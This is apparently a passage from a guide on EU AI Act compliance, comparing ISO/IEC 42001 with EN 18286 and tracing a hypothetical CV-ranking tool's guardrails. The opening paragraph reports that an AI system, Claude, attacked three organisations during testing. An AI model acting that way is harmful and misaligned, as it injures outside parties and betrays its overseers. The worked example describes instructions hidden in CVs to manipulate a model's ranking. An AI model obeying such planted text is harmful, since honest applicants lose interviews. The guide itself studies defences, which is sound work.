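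There is much less evidence on AI management systems themselves, since the standard is only three years old. Anthropic was certified about a year and a half before it reported that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. A certified company can therefore still have a serious failure, but one case cannot show whether such failures are more or less common among certified companies. The test environment may also have been outside the certificate's scope. A better study would compare the same filters before and after certification, using attacks that neither the company nor its auditors had chosen.

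## Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance, and what EN 18286 adds

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has satisfied outside auditors that it manages its AI according to that standard. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a different kind of management system, one that keeps each product within the law from design to withdrawal. CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 for this purpose.

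### The duty in Article 17 and the shortcut in Article 40

Article 17(1) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system, documented in written policies, procedures and instructions, that covers thirteen listed aspects. Some of these, such as record keeping, resources and the division of responsibilities, would be familiar to anyone who has worked with ISO/IEC 42001. Others come from product law. The provider needs a strategy for complying with the Act, including the conformity assessment and the handling of later changes, and procedures for design, testing, data management and the risk management required by Article 9. It also has to plan how it will monitor the AI system after sale, report serious incidents and communicate with authorities.

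One item on the list, particularly relevant to guardrails, requires the provider to record how else it will meet the requirements if harmonised standards do not cover them all or if it does not apply those standards in full. No harmonised standard yet covers how to test a filter, so the travel company has to write down its own test method for the tool that ranks job applicants.

A small provider may have a simpler quality management system than a large one, because Article 17(2) makes implementation proportionate to the provider's size. The quality management system must still be rigorous enough to ensure that the provider's AI systems comply.

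Article 40 gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements that a cited standard covers. According to the European Commission, each cited standard therefore has an annex that matches legal requirements to clauses. A provider should read that annex first, because a standard can discuss a subject at length without giving any presumption for it.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. European standards bodies can adopt an international standard in full, and a draft European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 already exists. But adopting it as an EN standard would not be enough to create the presumption, because the Commission would still have to cite the standard for the AI Act.

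### Different meanings of "risk" and "quality"

The European Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve for Article 17 and decided that it could not. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission cited "foundational differences in the understanding of the concept of 'risk'" and the different overall objectives of the two management systems.

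ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and that effect can be good or bad. Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose a stricter fraud filter would save the travel company's recruiters 300 hours a year but wrongly reject 20 more applicants. Under the ISO definition, the company can treat both as effects on its objectives and weigh them by its own criteria. Under the Act's definition, only the harm to the applicants is a risk, and the company has to judge whether that harm is acceptable.

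The contrast is less sharp in practice, because a certified company can't ignore the 20 applicants in the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. But the company decides how much weight to give them, within any limits other laws set.

EN 18286 also defines quality differently from ISO 9000, which sets the vocabulary of general quality management. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, by Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) of BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification, compares the two definitions. In ISO 9000, quality is the degree to which a product's characteristics meet the requirements of customers and other interested parties, while in EN 18286 it means meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. A tool that ranks job applicants could therefore please recruiters and have high quality under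 ISO 9000, but have poor quality under EN 18286 because it discriminates against some applicants.

The two standards also differ in what they assess. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines whether an organisation governs its AI responsibly. An assessment against EN 18286 examines whether a provider's management of a defined set of AI systems keeps each one in line with the Act throughout its life.

Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between the two management systems as high for scope, documents, leadership, planning, support and performance reviews, and find it weakest for controls on individual products. This is BSI's own assessment, and BSI has reason to present an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a good start because it certifies against that standard. But the assessment agrees with the lists in the two texts. One could therefore object that the Commission has made companies run two systems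 when one might have been enough. A certified company can probably keep its internal audits, training records and management reviews, and add the parts that concern each product.

According to the BSI comparison, ISO/IEC 42001 has nothing on the compliance strategy, incident reports under Article 73, or communication with authorities and notified bodies. This slightly understates what the standard covers, because its Annex A includes a plan for telling users about incidents. But such a plan does not ensure that the right authority gets a report within 15 days. ISO/IEC 42001 also has controls on data, but an organisation can exclude them if it gives reasons, whereas a provider cannot exclude any item in Article 17 this way.

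### What EN 18286 requires for each system

EN 18286 has rules for the organisation, including its leadership, planning and staff, that resemble those in ISO/IEC 42001. It also has rules that cover a product throughout its life, much as ISO 13485 does for medical devices. Naderi and colleagues argue that these product rules are necessary because the Act works like product law. Their slides use the clause numbers of the final draft, which can change between versions, so providers should take references from the published text.

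The travel company would begin with a **compliance strategy** for its ranking tool. The strategy records which legal requirements apply, which standards the company will use, how it will carry out the conformity assessment and how it will handle changes. It should also include the approved range for each filter's threshold, as proof that the company planned for later adjustments within that range.

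The company then turns the law into **testable requirements for this particular system**. "Avoid discrimination" is too vague to test, so the company might write "The input filter removes the applicant's date of birth before the model reads the application." That requirement can be tested, but it covers only a small part of the legal duty.

The next step is **verification and validation**. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it is suitable for its purpose. The filter might remove the date of birth from 1,995 of 2,000 sample applications and so pass a verification test with a target of 99.5%. Validation could still fail, because the model can infer an applicant's approximate age from the year they left school. The company should keep both results and a record of what it did about the failure. BSI describes these checks as gates, so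 the tool should not go to the next stage until it has passed them.

The **data procedures** also apply to guardrails, because a filter's test set is data. The company should record where the 2,000 applications came from, which languages they cover and whether anyone used them to train the filter.

The technical documentation explains what each filter does, which version is running and what it misses. Customers get separate instructions. If a hotel chain rents the tool, its recruiters need to know that the provider never tested the filter on scanned handwriting, but they don't need the source code.

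After launch, the provider follows its plan for **monitoring the system** and records block rates, complaints and checks of applications that passed the filter. The procedure for **serious incidents** names the person who decides whether to report, and a deputy for when that person is away. The rules on **contact with authorities** matter most after something has gone wrong. If an authority asks in June which fraud filter was running on 3 March, someone must know where to find the answer and have permission to share it.

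A company can use general procedures for all its systems, but it needs separate evidence for each one. Suppose the travel company uses the same prompt injection filter in its customer assistant and its ranking tool. It can write one test procedure for both, but it needs separate test results for the ranking tool, because a good result on emails about refunds does not show that the filter recognises hidden text in a CV.

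A company can reuse a test report prepared for ISO/IEC 42001 in this system without changes if the report names the product, the version and the requirement it supports. A report that gives a single average for all of the company's filters will be much less useful.

BSI compares EN 18286 to a hub where a provider brings together separate standards on risk, data, logging and the other requirements. EN 18286 does not replace the quality systems that sector-specific laws require, and it does not supply the risk management method for Article 9. It is also not a conformity assessment of the product.

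### What the presumption covers

EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

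The presumption covers Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. It does not cover the rest of Article 11, which sets out what the documentation has to show and contain. Following EN 18286 therefore helps to prove that the documentation exists and is current, but not that it is complete.

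EN 18286 changes rather little for a guardrail, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that the standard "changes everything". Suppose the travel company sets a target of catching 80% of manipulated CVs, documents its reasons, and reaches 82% in tests. It might follow EN 18286 perfectly, but an authority could still find that 82% is too low for the robustness that Article 15 requires, and the company would have no presumption of conformity to rely on. The same applies to human oversight, the training data and the acceptability of the remaining risk.

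Lawyers may also examine how far the presumption in Article 40 extends. In its 2025 request for standards, the European Commission described the presumption as applying to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which excludes Article 17, although the Commission asked for a standard on that article too. The Commission evidently considers the citation useful for Article 17, but a provider in a dispute should check the current wording of Article 40 before relying on the presumption alone. The provider's records would be good evidence of compliance whether or not the presumption applies.

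The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a standard's citation in the Official Journal if a member state or the European Parliament formally objects that the standard does not fully satisfy the law. A provider should therefore check the Official Journal from time to time, as well as its own audit calendar.

### The unfinished standards on filters and systems

The standards that would cover a filter's design and performance in more detail were still drafts in mid-2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), dated May, went to national members for enquiry, when they and the public can comment. The drafts on logging (CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)) and security (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026)) appeared in Slovenia's national edition on 1 July. BSI listed the remaining two as drafts later that month. As of October, EN 18286 was still the only one of these standards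 that had been published.

| Draft | Subject | Main article | What it could settle for a guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | When a filter is an acceptable answer to a risk |
| prEN 18284 | Data governance | 10 | How to document the data behind a trained classifier |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Which filter decisions to record |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | How to measure errors and resistance to unusual inputs |
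| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | How to test against deliberate attacks |

The last column describes what each standard could do, and the final texts may be less specific. Topics may also move between documents. BSI's list puts transparency and human oversight in the first part of prEN 18229, but the title of the July draft mentions only logging.

The pace of EN 18286 suggests roughly when the other standards might be ready. The Slovenian edition of its draft, in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is dated 1 January 2026, about nine and a half months before the citation. At the same pace, the logging and cybersecurity standards would reach the Official Journal in April 2027, nearly eight months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. These drafts may well take longer, though, because it is harder to agree on how a provider must test its system than to agree that it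 must.

The Commission's review could cause further delay. Under its checklist, tests in a harmonised standard must be reproducible and suitable for showing compliance objectively, and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. A rule to "test filters adequately" would have difficulty meeting either criterion. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the technical requirements' level of detail and with the standards' structure, scope and relationship to one another.

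If the standards come too late, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" under Article 41. A provider that follows them also gets a presumption of conformity, and one that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to adopt any, but said it could fill the gaps with guidance. Guidance would help providers choose a test method but would not give them a presumption of conformity.

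Until then, a provider can take ideas from a draft, but it should record which version it used and explain why the method suits its product. Describing a filter as "compliant with prEN 18282" would mislead customers, since the text can still change.

### Who has to assess a high-risk system

The conformity assessment that Article 43 requires before launch is separate from any voluntary certificate. The provider either carries it out itself under Annex VI or has a notified body do so under Annex VII.

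| | Voluntary certificate | Annex VI | Annex VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | A certification body the company hires | The provider | A notified body |
| What they examine | The management system within the chosen scope | The quality management system, the technical documentation, and whether development and monitoring match it | The quality management system and the technical documentation, with later surveillance |
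| When the Act requires it | Never | For most Annex III uses, including recruitment | For some biometric systems |
| What a good result allows | Advertising the certificate within its scope | Declaring that the system conforms and adding the CE marking | The same, with the notified body's approval |

One of the BSI slides wrongly states that "any provider or deployer" of a high-risk system will need a third-party conformity assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers follow an internal procedure, without a notified body, for the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include education, recruitment and law enforcement. Deployers do not have to carry out a conformity assessment unless they become providers. BSI sells third-party assessments, so a company that hears this claim from a salesperson should check the article before signing a contract.

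The travel company can therefore assess its ranking tool itself. Nobody outside the company has to test its fraud filter with simulated attacks before launch, although an authority can investigate later. This makes the company's own test records more important, because they may be the only evidence from before launch.

The provider of a biometric system (point 1 of Annex III) may choose between the two procedures if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the requirements. It must go to a notified body if neither exists, if it has not applied them in full, or for any part of a standard that the Commission published with a restriction. EN 18286 alone does not cover the requirements for the system, so providers of biometric systems will need a notified body in December 2027 unless the other standards or common specifications arrive in time.

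A provider can normally choose any notified body. But if law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then keeps the quality management system under surveillance. If it doubts the provider's tests, it can demand more evidence, and if it remains dissatisfied, it must test the system itself. The provider must also tell the notified body about changes that could affect compliance. It may therefore have to report replacing a filter that blocks fake photographs in a face recognition system, even if its engineers consider the change routine.

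For products under Annex I, such as medical devices, the provider follows the conformity assessment procedure in the relevant product law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. These products are high-risk only if that law already requires a third-party assessment, which may explain why the BSI slide applied the rule to everyone.

Certificates against EN 18286 can cause similar confusion, because the presumption of conformity depends on whether the provider follows the standard. A provider can have the presumption without a certificate, and can lose it despite holding one if it neglects its procedures. The certificate is still useful as evidence that outside auditors examined the system and found it in order. Customers may ask for one, and the audit can reveal gaps before an authority finds them. However, the certificate cannot replace the assessment under Annex VI or VII.

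### Using EN 18286 for systems that are not high-risk

The travel company's customer assistant is not high-risk, so Article 17 does not apply to it. The company might still want to manage it under EN 18286, if only to avoid having two sets of rules. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) encourages this and describes the AI standards as usable by all companies, whatever their level of risk.

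Naderi and colleagues are more cautious. They went through the final draft clause by clause and estimated how well it would work for a provider without high-risk systems:

- About 47% of the clauses would work as they are.
- About 37% would need some reinterpretation.
- About 16% would lose their content, because they depend on duties that only providers of high-risk systems have.

The estimate seems to count short and long clauses equally, so the 16% may be more important than it sounds. According to BSI's list, the 16% includes the compliance strategy, the technical documentation and the monitoring of products after sale, which are the main reasons for having a separate standard. Without them, the company would have something fairly close to ISO/IEC 42001.

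The list is more encouraging for guardrails, since the clause on verification and validation works unchanged and the one on data management needs only reinterpretation. The company could therefore require its assistant's output check to pass a test before every update, like the filters in the ranking tool.

A certificate is harder to justify because quality in EN 18286 means meeting regulatory requirements, and few of those apply to the assistant. Naderi and colleagues warn that the certified "quality" then means almost nothing unless the company declares which requirements it is using instead. They see value in the standard's methods and discipline, not in formal conformity. Their warning deserves some weight because it goes against the interest of BSI, which would earn money from more certificates. The exact percentages are less reliable, since other reviewers might well sort the clauses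 differently.

For most companies without high-risk systems, it would be sensible to borrow the test procedures and spend the certification fee on better tests.

### Disputes over how the standards are made

The standards gain legal effect when they are cited, but private bodies write them. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI, and that the public could not find out who the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public.

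The Commission replied that standards need technical experts and that companies are the main users of standards. It also cited a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee. That figure does not fully answer the complaint, because the Commission has no official statistics on the matter and an "independent" expert may have clients in the industry. The group wanted consultants to disclose such clients.

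Small companies and consumers do have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group that produced EN 18286. ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standardisation, contributed from the beginning, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents the result as a gain for consumers. But attending every meeting takes time and money, and large technology companies have more of both.

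The speed of the work caused another dispute. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to deal with the delays. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard could be published straight after a successful enquiry, without the usual formal vote. The concern is that fewer people decide on the text and national members lose the chance to reject late changes. In defence of the measures, the public enquiry remains, and a standard that arrives after the legal deadline cannot protect anyone in the meantime. According to Danish Standards, EN 18286 did pass a formal vote. The shortcut is therefore more of a concern for the later standards, where a small change to a test method could decide which filters pass.

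Access to the finished text is also in dispute. The AI Act is free to read, but EN 18286 is for sale. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards once it has cited them. That reasoning should have applied to EN 18286 since October 2026, so a rejected job applicant could request the text from the Commission. Requesting a document is less convenient than downloading it for free, though, and small firms may end up paying for the standard.

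The Commission maintains that drafts, by contrast, have no legal effect and that releasing working papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), the European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. These papers could show, for instance, who had asked for a weaker test and why.

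The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work before approving it. The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press for more openness and suggested ways to do so. The standards on risk, logging and cybersecurity will show whether the Commission follows these suggestions.

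## Linking each legal duty to a guardrail and a management-system clause

A company that runs a guardrail under ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 18286 collects test results, logs and audit reports, and an authority will want to know which legal duty each supports. The table below shows these links. The clause numbers show where an organisation can plan and document the work, but following a clause does not in itself fulfil the duty.

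EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only for Article 17(1) and part of Article 11. The clause numbers for EN 18286 come from the final draft, as listed by Naderi and colleagues. For monitoring and incidents, the table gives only the main clause because their slides do not number these parts consistently.

| Duty in the AI Act | What the guardrail does | Evidence it yields | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 | Still to do by other means |
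|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned sexual material (Art. 5) | Blocks requests; checks finished images | Failure rates by type of misuse | 6.1.2, 6.1.3, A.6.2.4 | None | Prove consent; correct reported misuse |
| Manipulation, social scoring (Art. 5) | Blocks some false claims | Samples of conversations | 6.1.4, A.5 | None | Decide not to run the practice |
| Risk management (Art. 9) | Reduces risks that design cannot remove | Results against a preset threshold | 6.1.2 to 6.1.4, 8.2 to 8.4 | 8, without a method | Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
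| Training and test data (Art. 10) | Removes details from live inputs | Origin of the filter's own test set | A.7 | 8.5 | Examine the model's data for bias |
| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | Nothing directly | Version history, test reports | 7.5, A.6.2.7 | 8.7 | Write the full file |
| Logging (Art. 12) | Records its decisions | Time, score, version | A.6.2.8 | 8.3.2.1 | Log what passes as well |
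| Instructions (Art. 13) | Explains why it held a case | Known gaps | A.8.2 | 8.7 | Write instructions for deployers |
| Human oversight (Art. 14) | Holds cases for a person | Review times, overrides | A.9.2, A.9.3 | 8.3.2.1 | Make it possible to override any output |
| Accuracy, robustness, security (Art. 15) | Catches some manipulated inputs | Detection and false positive rates | A.6.2.4, A.6.2.6 | 8.4 | Test the model; secure the servers |
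| Quality management (Art. 17) | Is one of the controls to manage | Owner, tests, changes | 4 to 10 | Whole standard | Apply it to each system |
| Supplier agreements (Art. 25) | Nothing | The supplier's error rates | A.10.2, A.10.3 | 8.7, for the documentation | Sign a written agreement |
| Deployers' duties (Art. 26) | Enforces some limits on use | Settings, logs | A.9.2, A.9.4 | None | Appoint overseers; inform workers |
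| Conformity assessment (Art. 43) | Nothing | Test records for the file | None | 4.4, for the plan | Carry out the assessment |
| Disclosure and marking (Art. 50) | Adds notices and marks | Detector results | A.8.2 | None | Judge which content needs a label |
| General-purpose models (Art. 53) | Blocks some copied text | Match rates | A.6.2.7, A.8.2 | None | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary |
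| Models with systemic risk (Art. 55) | Blocks dangerous requests | Results with and without the filter | 6.1.2, A.6.2.4 | None | Decide on release; protect the weights |
| Monitoring after sale (Art. 72) | Counts blocks | Trends | 9.1, A.6.2.6 | 9 | Check samples of what passed |
| Serious incidents (Art. 73) | Logs the event | Course of the failure | 10.2; A.8.4 for users | 9; 7.3.3 for contact with authorities | Decide whether to report, in time |

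EN 18286 has no entry for banned outputs, transparency or general-purpose models because it is written for Article 17, which binds only providers of high-risk systems. A provider of general-purpose models can use EN 18286's test procedures, but will usually find the Code of Practice a better guide to what the AI Office expects. The ISO/IEC 42001 column has an entry in almost every row because the standard is worded generally enough to fit nearly any AI risk. An entry there therefore shows little about how much of the duty a certified company has already performed.

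### One manipulated CV, from risk entry to reporting decision

Suppose the travel company starts selling other employers its tool for ranking job applicants in January 2028. It bought the language model from one firm and, from another, a classifier that detects planted instructions. A hotel chain uses the tool for about 20,000 applications a year.

One entry in the company's risk register describes an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. The model ranks this person too high, and a better candidate loses an interview. The company expects 100 such CVs a year from the hotel chain, and in trials without controls, 60 out of 100 changed the ranking. The entry refers to two articles of the EU AI Act: Article 9, on risk management, and Article 15, which covers inputs crafted to make a model fail. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it belongs in the risk assessment required by clause 6.1.2 and also in the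 impact assessment, because the harm falls on other applicants.

Article 9 puts design measures first, so the company makes the tool read only text that a person could see on the page. This excludes white text on a white background and reduces the expected number of distorted rankings from 60 to 40. Tiny grey print in a footer still gets through, so the company adds the classifier, which holds suspicious CVs for a recruiter but never rejects them. The company lists the classifier as a separate control in its statement of applicability.

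**The acceptance threshold.** The company accepts at most two distorted rankings a year, so the classifier has to stop 95% of the remaining 40. Paul and Nandy propose a formula for setting such a threshold:

T = max(F, B − d)

F is a minimum based on the state of the art, B is the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation, and d is the largest drop the provider will tolerate. Suppose the best published result on a comparable test is 94%, the documented performance is 98%, and the provider tolerates a drop of two percentage points. The threshold is then 96%, the higher of 94% and 96%.

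The formula does not include the harm. If the company had tolerated a drop of four points, the threshold would have been 94%, below the 95% that the risk entry requires. Adding the provider's own risk limit as a third term would be safer, because the threshold could then never fall below that limit.

Before launch, the company tests the classifier on 100 manipulated CVs in each of five languages, and it catches 98 in each. It also holds 12 of 2,000 unmanipulated CVs, which a recruiter then has to read. After launch, the tool logs the time, the classifier's score and version, and the result for every CV, including those that pass.

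On 9 May the supplier updates the classifier on its servers. The contract requires notice of "major" updates, but the supplier considers this one minor and tells nobody. On 12 June a hotel recruiter interviews the top-ranked applicant for a head chef job and learns that the applicant has never worked in a kitchen. The recruiter finds a line of pale German text at the bottom of the CV and informs the travel company the same day.

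The log records a version change on 9 May. The company repeats its test and finds that the classifier still catches 98 of 100 manipulated CVs in each of four languages, but only 53 of 100 in German. The total is 445 out of 500, or 89%, well below the threshold.

As a correction, the company returns to the old version that evening. The hotel chain then uses it to recheck the roughly 1,900 CVs received since 9 May. It finds four manipulated CVs that the new version missed, two of which had pushed another applicant off a shortlist. The tool has reached its annual limit in five weeks. The hotel chain reopens both shortlists.

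To remove the cause, the company changes the tool so that when the classifier's version number changes, it holds every CV for manual review until the classifier's owner has signed off a new test. The company also renegotiates the contract to cover all updates, because the original problem arose from what the supplier considered a minor change.

At the next surveillance audit, the ISO/IEC 42001 auditor compares the log with the test records. The company's plan required a test after every change to the classifier, but nobody ran one after 9 May. The auditor records a nonconformity, probably a minor one if the company ran its other tests on time, and checks that the correction works.

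Someone assessing the company against EN 18286 would also check whether it had recorded what the failure meant for the system's compliance with Article 15, updated its technical documentation, and decided whether the update was a substantial modification. The update was unplanned and reduced the system's robustness, so it fits the definition quite well. The company doesn't have to assess the new version because it went back to the one it had already assessed, but this may not excuse the five weeks between the update and the rollback.

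If this was a serious incident, the company must report it by 27 June, 15 days after learning of the problem. Nobody was injured, so the decision depends on whether the failure breached EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Two applicants temporarily lost a place because others cheated. The company finds no sign that sex, origin or another protected characteristic played a part, and decides not to report. It records its reasons because an authority may later disagree.

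The decision would probably be different if the new version had also held back honest CVs from non-native speakers and the hotel chain had rejected them unread, because that could be discrimination. Even without a serious incident, Article 20 requires a provider to correct a non-compliant system and inform deployers, so the company also has to tell its other customers.

### Who holds the records

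No single company in this case has all the evidence.

| Record | Holder | Access for others |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation and summary of training content | Model provider | The summary is public; the travel company receives the documentation written for customers |
| Classifier's training data, internal tests and release notes | Guardrail supplier | The travel company sees what its contract covers |
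| Risk entry, threshold, test CVs and technical documentation | Travel company | Authorities can demand them |
| Log of scores, versions and decisions | Travel company, which hosts the tool | The hotel chain can export entries about its own applicants |
| Original CVs, recruiters' reviews and hiring decisions | Hotel chain | The travel company needs its help to repeat old rankings |
| Audit report and corrective action | Travel company and certification body | Customers may ask for a summary |
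| Reasons for not reporting | Travel company | Authorities can demand them |

The gaps tend to appear between companies. Paul and Nandy give the example of a financial advice chatbot whose provider had bought a model and fine-tuned it on 42,000 question-and-answer pairs. The model provider's summary of its training content was in order, but a contractor had supplied a third of the pairs, and nobody had documented how the contractor checked their quality. The chatbot's provider was responsible for the fine-tuning data and could not have obtained the missing documentation from the model provider.

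In the recruitment case, the weakest point is the supplier's release notes. The travel company could prove that the version had changed, but only the supplier knew why the German results had dropped. A contract that gives the customer access to this information after a failure is therefore more useful than one that only promises a high detection rate.

### Published mappings and how their makers counted

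Several organisations have published tables that match ISO/IEC 42001 to the AI Act, often with a percentage for the overlap. According to a paper from the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, written with AI assistance, the standard provides 70–80% of the organisational foundation for complying with the Act.

Braidwood's mapping, *ISO 42001 vs EU AI Act*, gives the same range, but for how much of the Act's high-risk requirements the standard covers. The two figures measure different things, so they do not confirm each other. The mapping rates four of its six areas as highly aligned and two as partly aligned. Counting only the high ratings gives 67%, and counting each partial rating as a half gives 83%. The published range lies between these values, but the mapping does not explain how it was calculated. It applies the range to Articles 9 to 15 but has no row for Article 15. It also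 gives no measurements to support its claim that certified companies comply 30–40% faster.

Braidwood runs GLACIS, a company that sells logging software, and the mapping lists automatic logging as typically the largest gap. This may be an honest opinion, but the mapping compares Article 12 only with the standard's general clause on monitoring and omits control A.6.2.8, which covers event logs. That control is less strict than Article 12, but including it would have made the gap look smaller.

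Modulos, which sells AI compliance software, has one set of controls for ISO/IEC 42001 and another for the AI Act. For a single AI system, the two sets share nine controls. These make up 31% of the ISO set and 8% of the AI Act set, which implies about 29 ISO controls and 110 AI Act controls.

Other counts by the same company are very different. According to Modulos' *AI Governance Taxonomy*, companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse up to 50% of controls. A diagram in Modulos' *AI governance frameworks compared*, which also includes NIST's risk management framework, shows 59 shared controls, 10 unique to ISO/IEC 42001 and 63 unique to the AI Act. If ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act share all 59, these make up roughly half of the AI Act's controls. The 8% figure covers only controls for a single system, so controls that apply to the whole organisation may explain much of the difference.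 That would fit the finding by Naderi and colleagues that the overlap is weakest for individual products.

Neither the 70–80% nor the 8% measures legal compliance. The 70–80% figure describes groundwork, and a company could have all of it and still sell a ranking tool that nobody has tested. The 8% figure depends on how finely Modulos divides the law into tasks. If Modulos merged its 110 or so AI Act controls into 55 and left the nine shared ones unchanged, the overlap would double to 16% without any change in the law or in anyone's product.

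Both figures also leave out how much each item matters. Missing one training record and skipping the conformity assessment may each count as one control, but only skipping the assessment makes a launch unlawful. An overlap figure also doesn't show whether a control works. In the recruitment case, the figure would have been the same on 8 May as on 10 May, when the classifier was missing almost half of the manipulated German CVs.

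The percentages may still help a company estimate how much paperwork it can reuse. The ratings by area from Naderi and colleagues are more useful for this than a single total because they show where work remains.

### Academic attempts at a common taxonomy

Researchers have tried to find a structure that connects the different texts without treating them as equivalent. Dhiman compares ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the NIST framework in five layers: their purpose, what they govern, how they define risk, their controls, and the evidence they produce. Dhiman sorts the controls into eight areas, such as data, human oversight and suppliers, which are meant to stay the same when deadlines or articles change.

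A chain of references connects the layers. For the ranking tool, the chain could run from the principle of non-discrimination to the company's fairness policy, then to a method for measuring bias, the duty in Article 10 and finally the test report. An engineer can follow it down to see what to build, and an auditor can start from a test and trace back why it exists.

The most useful idea is to record the result of each risk assessment separately. The AI Act classifies the ranking tool as high-risk because of its use, even if the company's own tests show that little risk remains. If the company averaged the two results, it might treat a legal duty as optional. Dhiman also calls it a "category error" to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of legal compliance.

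The eight areas are broad, which makes them stable but hides some differences. For human oversight, the taxonomy refers to "Annex A oversight controls", but none of the nine objectives in Annex A is specifically about oversight, which the standard covers mainly in its guidance on the responsible use of AI. A reader could easily assume that the standard contains a close equivalent of Article 14. Dhiman has not yet tested the taxonomy in a company, and proposes to measure whether it reduces duplicated controls and finds more gaps than separate compliance programmes do.

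Dhiman also cites UGAF-ITS, a framework for intelligent transport systems that merges the same three texts into twelve controls. Twelve controls are easier to manage than over a hundred, but each must cover several duties that differ in detail.

Raza and colleagues start from test results instead of clauses. They link six of their eight rating areas, all except capability and fairness, to the duties in Articles 53 and 55, to the Code of Practice, or to both. For example, energy measurements go into the model's technical documentation, and attack tests support the evaluation required by Article 55. This makes their work useful for general-purpose models, which EN 18286 does not cover. They also want independent evaluators to repeat 2% of the submitted evaluations, more checking than any of the vendors' mappings involves.

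But the framework mainly evaluates finished systems, including their prompts, tools and guardrails, while Articles 53 and 55 apply to models. A chatbot with a strict filter might get a good safety rating even if the model behind it is dangerous. To use the tests for Article 55, a model provider would have to run them with the filter switched off. Raza and colleagues state that their framework does not replace a legal conformity assessment.

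The 43 automatic checks by Paul and Nandy are the most concrete of these attempts. Paul and Nandy deliberately leave out quality management, conformity assessment and registration, which they regard as organisational work. EN 18286 covers much of that work, so a provider could run the checks within a management system that follows the standard.

### Errors that mappings invite

Similar wording can make two different duties look alike. Braidwood pairs the data requirements of Article 10 with clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 including 6.2, which covers setting objectives for AI. The standard's controls on data are in part A.7 of its annex. A company that followed this mapping might show an authority its list of objectives when it needed to show where its training data came from.

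The mapping by Raza and colleagues contains a subtler case. It links its robustness rating to the cybersecurity duty in Article 55, yet it defines robustness as stability under changes that are not attacks, and rates resistance to attacks under safety. A provider could therefore submit excellent robustness results that contain no evidence about attackers. The remedy in both cases is to write out who must do what, and for which product, before looking for a matching clause.

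Companies also tend to treat a row as finished once it contains a control. In a second case study, Paul and Nandy examined a marketing text generator whose filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful outputs but let through 34% of misleading claims that were technically true. The entry "output filter: yes" would have been correct but would have hidden this problem. The entry should name the failures the filter was tested for, and the row should stay open until someone has dealt with the remaining failures.

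One control often supports several duties, each of which also needs other controls. The classifier in the recruitment case contributes to Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15, but does not fulfil any of them on its own.

Finally, mappings become outdated, as several did in 2026. Braidwood's mapping, updated in June, still gives 2 August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems, with a note about the proposed postponement. Paul and Nandy also use the old date. Dhiman's taxonomy includes the political agreement of May 2026 but describes harmonised standards as still to come, and the Commission cited the first one in October. Each work was reasonable when it appeared, but a company that copied them into its compliance software and never updated it would now have the wrong dates and lack the only presumption of conformity available.

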